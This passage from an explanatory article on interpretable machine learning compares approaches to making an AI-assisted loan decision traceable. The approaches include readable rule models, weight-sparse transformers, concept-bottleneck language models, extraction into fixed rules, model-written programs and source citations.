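$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

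With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule cuts errors by at least one percentage point.

Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. Accuracy varied by at most 1% between algorithms, but the team could read the models, which helped them correct the data and significantly improve the predictions. Both examples come from her own field, and she concedes that readable models take more effort and expertise to build. She also accepts that deep learning has major advantages in computer vision, though she thinks some readability is possible there too.

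No readable model yet does what a large language model does. CORELS can't read a covering letter, answer a customer's question or write software. That is a weak reason to use a language model for the bank's lending decision, because the bank's original tree needed only five figures from a form. Rudin suggests a possible law against using a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Under such a law, the bank would have to go back to the tree if it predicted repayment as well as the language model.

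### Training with most weights at zero

Other researchers have tried to make language models themselves easier to read. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons (superposition). Their method has four steps:

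1. Train the model on Python code. After every update, set all but the largest numbers in each weight matrix to zero. The share that survives shrinks gradually during training, and in the sparsest models it ends at about one in 1,000.
2. Pick a simple task with two possible answers. The researchers wrote 20 of these.
3. Prune the model to a circuit for that task. Software looks for the smallest set of nodes that still performs well, where a node is a neuron or a single channel in the attention or residual stream. It freezes all other nodes at their average values.
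4. Test the circuit in both directions. It is sufficient if it does the task while everything else stays frozen. It is necessary if freezing only the circuit ruins the full model's performance.

The standard for performing well was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

### How a sparse model closes a quotation

In Python, quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and nine connections.

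In the first layer, one neuron detects opening quotation marks and is positive for either type. A second neuron indicates the type and is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's output to locate the opening mark, then copies the type from there to the last position.

Suppose the text has ten tokens (the numbers are invented). The detector gives the opening mark an attention score of 5 and the other nine tokens a score of 0. The head's weighting on the opening mark is then

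$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9e^0} \approx 0.94$$

If the type is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one and 0 elsewhere, the head outputs 0.94 for a double mark and −0.94 for a single one. A positive output raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative output raises the score of the single closing mark.

This is almost as readable as the bank's tree, because an auditor can name each step, change it and predict the result. The labels are less reliable outside the task. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes kept exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

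A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. Two brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give only 0.05, which suggests the circuit will treat a long nested list as a flat one. The researchers tested this prediction on the full, unpruned model, which did close long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models (ordinary ones, with few zero weights) of similar ability made the same mistake.

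### The price of sparsity

To compare circuit sizes, Gao and colleagues pruned a sparse and a dense model that predicted code equally well. At the same loss on the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller.

However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because a GPU's fastest units multiply solid blocks of numbers and can't skip scattered zeros. In an H100, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the other units perform only about 60 trillion. For a given total size, models with more zero weights are also less capable. Increasing total size while keeping the number of nonzero weights constant improved both ability and readability.

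The researchers tried only small models. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and even an 8-billion-parameter language model has hundreds of times as many. Most experiments used eight layers and at most 256 tokens of text, which is too little for a loan application plus a lending policy. The work is also slow, since each of the three circuits they examined closely took about a day, although they had picked ones that looked simple.

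The researchers do not expect to train leading models to be sparse. They suggest using a sparse model to interpret a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the quote-type signal in a sparse model from double to single and translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. This shows that the two models shared a usable signal, but both had only four layers.

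### Whether pruning finds the model's own method

An independent replication, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026), mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It also showed that a small, readable circuit can misrepresent the model.

In one test, the pruned model had to predict "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same clause about a man. No model would have learned this nonsense task from ordinary stories, but pruning still found about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The sensible task of choosing "she" or "he" took about ten. Pruning can evidently assemble a mechanism from parts that the model uses for other purposes.

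Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori pruned only on sentences that paired a man and a woman, where matching the first person's gender and choosing the opposite of the second person's gender always give the same answer, just as the income and postcode models did for every past applicant. When both people had the same gender, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it must have been matching the first name. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs found only the rule based on the second name.

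Drori blames the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training itself is promising. The replication also switched nodes off instead of freezing them at their averages, which may have made its circuits less faithful than OpenAI's.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided pruning by testing one weight at a time. They set a weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote short Python functions to describe those places, such as "the previous token is a quotation mark". To score a function, they restored the weight only where the function said it mattered:

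$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{remaining increase in loss}}{\text{increase with the weight removed everywhere}}$$

If removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.010, and restoring it in those places reduces the increase to 0.002, recovery is 0.8. Restoring the weight everywhere except those places should recover little. A function passed if recovery was at least 0.75 in the first case and at most 0.25 in the second, and if the function applied to no more than half of the text.

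In the strictest version of the test, which repeats it on ten new pieces of text, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed, as did 9.6% in Drori's. The pass rate was 1.5% in a dense model with the same design as Drori's and 0.4% in the dense model Pythia-70M. These results are good independent evidence that sparse training makes weights easier to describe. However, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model still lack a reliable description, and the descriptions cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

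### Predictions that pass through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models first convert the input into named concepts and then predict from those concepts. Earlier versions for language often lost accuracy and left the relationship between concepts and answers unclear, according to *CLMN* (2025).

The company Guide Labs has built a much larger one, Steerling-8B. Its technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), puts the model's average benchmark score within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The company used software to label its training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as "Investing and Capital Markets". Just before the output, the model splits its final vector *h* into three parts:

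$$h = \text{named concepts} + \text{unnamed concepts} + \text{remainder}$$

Because the last step is linear, the score of any output token is exactly the sum of the contributions from each concept and from the remainder. In the company's example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock. The largest contribution to one passage of the reply came from "Risk and Danger" (0.017), followed by "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011).

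The remainder makes the parts add up exactly even if the concepts are badly chosen, as the error terms do in an attribution graph. How much of the score comes from named concepts therefore matters more than whether the parts add up. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* reports that larger models rely more on concepts and less on the remainder, but many of those concepts are unnamed.

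The split also explains only the final step. If Steerling-8B refused the loan, an auditor could see that a concept like "household debt" contributed, but not how billions of weights in the layers below determined how active that concept was. A concept might also contain information its name doesn't suggest, as in Guide Labs' example of a "sports" concept that also contains information about gender. If "household debt" contained information about the applicant's surname, the auditor would see the surname's influence counted as household debt. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) finds that concept-based models generally connect concepts to their names through a penalty in training, not through the architecture, so nothing guarantees that the connection holds. Allowing only named concepts would remove the remainder, but such models are less capable because the names rarely cover everything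 a task requires.

The company's scaling experiments found a small penalty for the concept module that did not grow with the amount of computing. Only the company has measured this so far, but if others confirm it, concepts will carry a far smaller penalty than sparse weights.

Claims about tracing Steerling-8B's output to its training data need more caution. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), said that people could trace any token to its training data, and its *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) described tracing an output to the documents that shaped it. But the technical report describes a search for training passages that resemble the output, and explicitly states that this does not show causation. The measure of resemblance also depends partly on a different model, which produced the index of passages.

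Little evidence comes from outside the company. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), which used Steerling-8B, concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors despite nearly perfect internal representations. This result concerns repairing a model, and a trace could be accurate without being useful for repairs. But it counts against the company's promise that an auditor can find the responsible concept and simply reduce its influence.

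### Letting a fixed rule make the decision

The bank could also leave the language model as it is but use it only to read the application, payslips and letters and fill in five fields: income, missed payments, loan amount, debt payments and months in the job. The original five-rule tree would then decide on the application.

Everything after the five fields is as traceable as before. The extraction remains opaque, but a person can check its result against the documents. Suppose the applicant writes, "I have been here for 20 months, since the company bought my old employer, where I spent four years." The model might enter 20 months or 68. Rule 5 refuses the loan at 20 months and approves it at 68. The applicant may never learn why the model entered 20, but she can see the figure, point to her letter and ask the bank to correct it. Concept bottleneck models permit the same kind of correction.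 *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of an expert who changes a bird's "wing color" from blue to red.

Having only five fields also limits entry errors like those in COMPAS. If each field has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is

$$1 - 0.99^5 \approx 4.9\%$$

That is still about 9,800 of the bank's 200,000 applications a year, though many of the errors would not change the verdict.

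The surname can now affect the decision only by changing one of the five values. An auditor can resubmit the same documents under different surnames and compare the values, which would reveal a change from 38 months to 37 even if the verdict stayed the same.

This protection works only if the fields have right answers. If the bank adds a field called "reliability of applicant, from 1 to 10", nobody can check the score against a payslip. The language model would in effect be making the decision again, and the tree would only pass it on.

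### Having the model write the rule

A language model could also turn the bank's written lending policy into a program. The end of the program might look like this:

```
if debts / income > 0.40 and months < 36:
    decision = "refuse"
```

For the refused applicant, 0.45 is more than 0.40 and 20 is less than 36, so anyone can follow the refusal. We still can't tell why the model wrote these particular lines, but that matters less because people can read and test them. If the model had written `months <= 36`, the program would refuse people with exactly 36 months in the job, whom the policy accepts. A reviewer could find the mistake by testing 35, 36 and 37 months.

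The tests should include cases that the language model did not see while writing. In the study by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, Python functions for 12% of Pythia-70M's weights passed on the text that the language model had used to write them, but only 5% passed on new text.

The bank should also have the model write the program once, review it, and use it for every applicant. If the model wrote a new program for each application, the applicant's surname could influence which rules it wrote, even if every program was readable. A long program can also be hard to trace, as the random forest was. And if one line calls a language model to judge whether the covering letter sounds trustworthy, the program again contains an opaque step.

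### Why a cited source may not be the cause

Many AI products show sources next to their answers, but a source can support an answer without having influenced it. Suppose the bank's language model refuses the loan and cites the section of the lending policy that sets the 40% limit. A reader can check that the section exists and that it supports the refusal. But the model may have refused because of the surname and then found a passage that fits, or because it had learned from its training data that banks often use such limits.

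An auditor who controls the retrieved documents can test the influence by changing the limit in that section from 40% to 50% and running the application again. The applicant's debts are 45% of her income, so they are now within the limit. If the model still refuses and cites the same section, the 40% figure was not necessary for the refusal. If it approves, the figure made a difference. Deleting the section is a weaker test because another document may state the same limit.

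Citations are still useful because they let a reader check whether an answer is right, which is often what the reader wants to know. The refused applicant also wants to know why the bank refused her, and a citation can suggest a cause to investigate but can't establish it.

### Choosing between the approaches

| Approach | What people can trace | What stays opaque | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small rule-based model | The whole decision, from figures to verdict | Nothing inside the model | Expert effort, and data in meaningful columns |
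| Weight-sparse transformer | Simple behaviours of small models | Most weights and all complex behaviour so far | 100 to 1,000 times the computing |
| Concept-based language model | The last step, from concepts to output | How the model arrives at the concepts, and the unnamed part | Somewhat lower benchmark scores, by the developer's account |
| Extraction followed by a fixed rule | Everything after the extraction | The extraction, though people can check its results | Checking fields, and losing whatever the fields omit |
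| Program written by a model | Every run of the program | Why the model wrote it that way | Review and testing |
| Cited sources | Which text the answer points to | Whether that text affected the answer | Little, plus a rerun for each source tested |

For the loan, extraction followed by the tree gives the applicant most of what she needs, with modest drawbacks. For example, if her letter explains that one of her debts ends next month, the five fields can't record that, so the bank would need a person who can overrule the tree. A general chatbot can't use this solution, because nobody can list in advance the fields and rules for every question people might ask. For such systems, the remaining options are to build more readable language models or to get better at reading existing ones.
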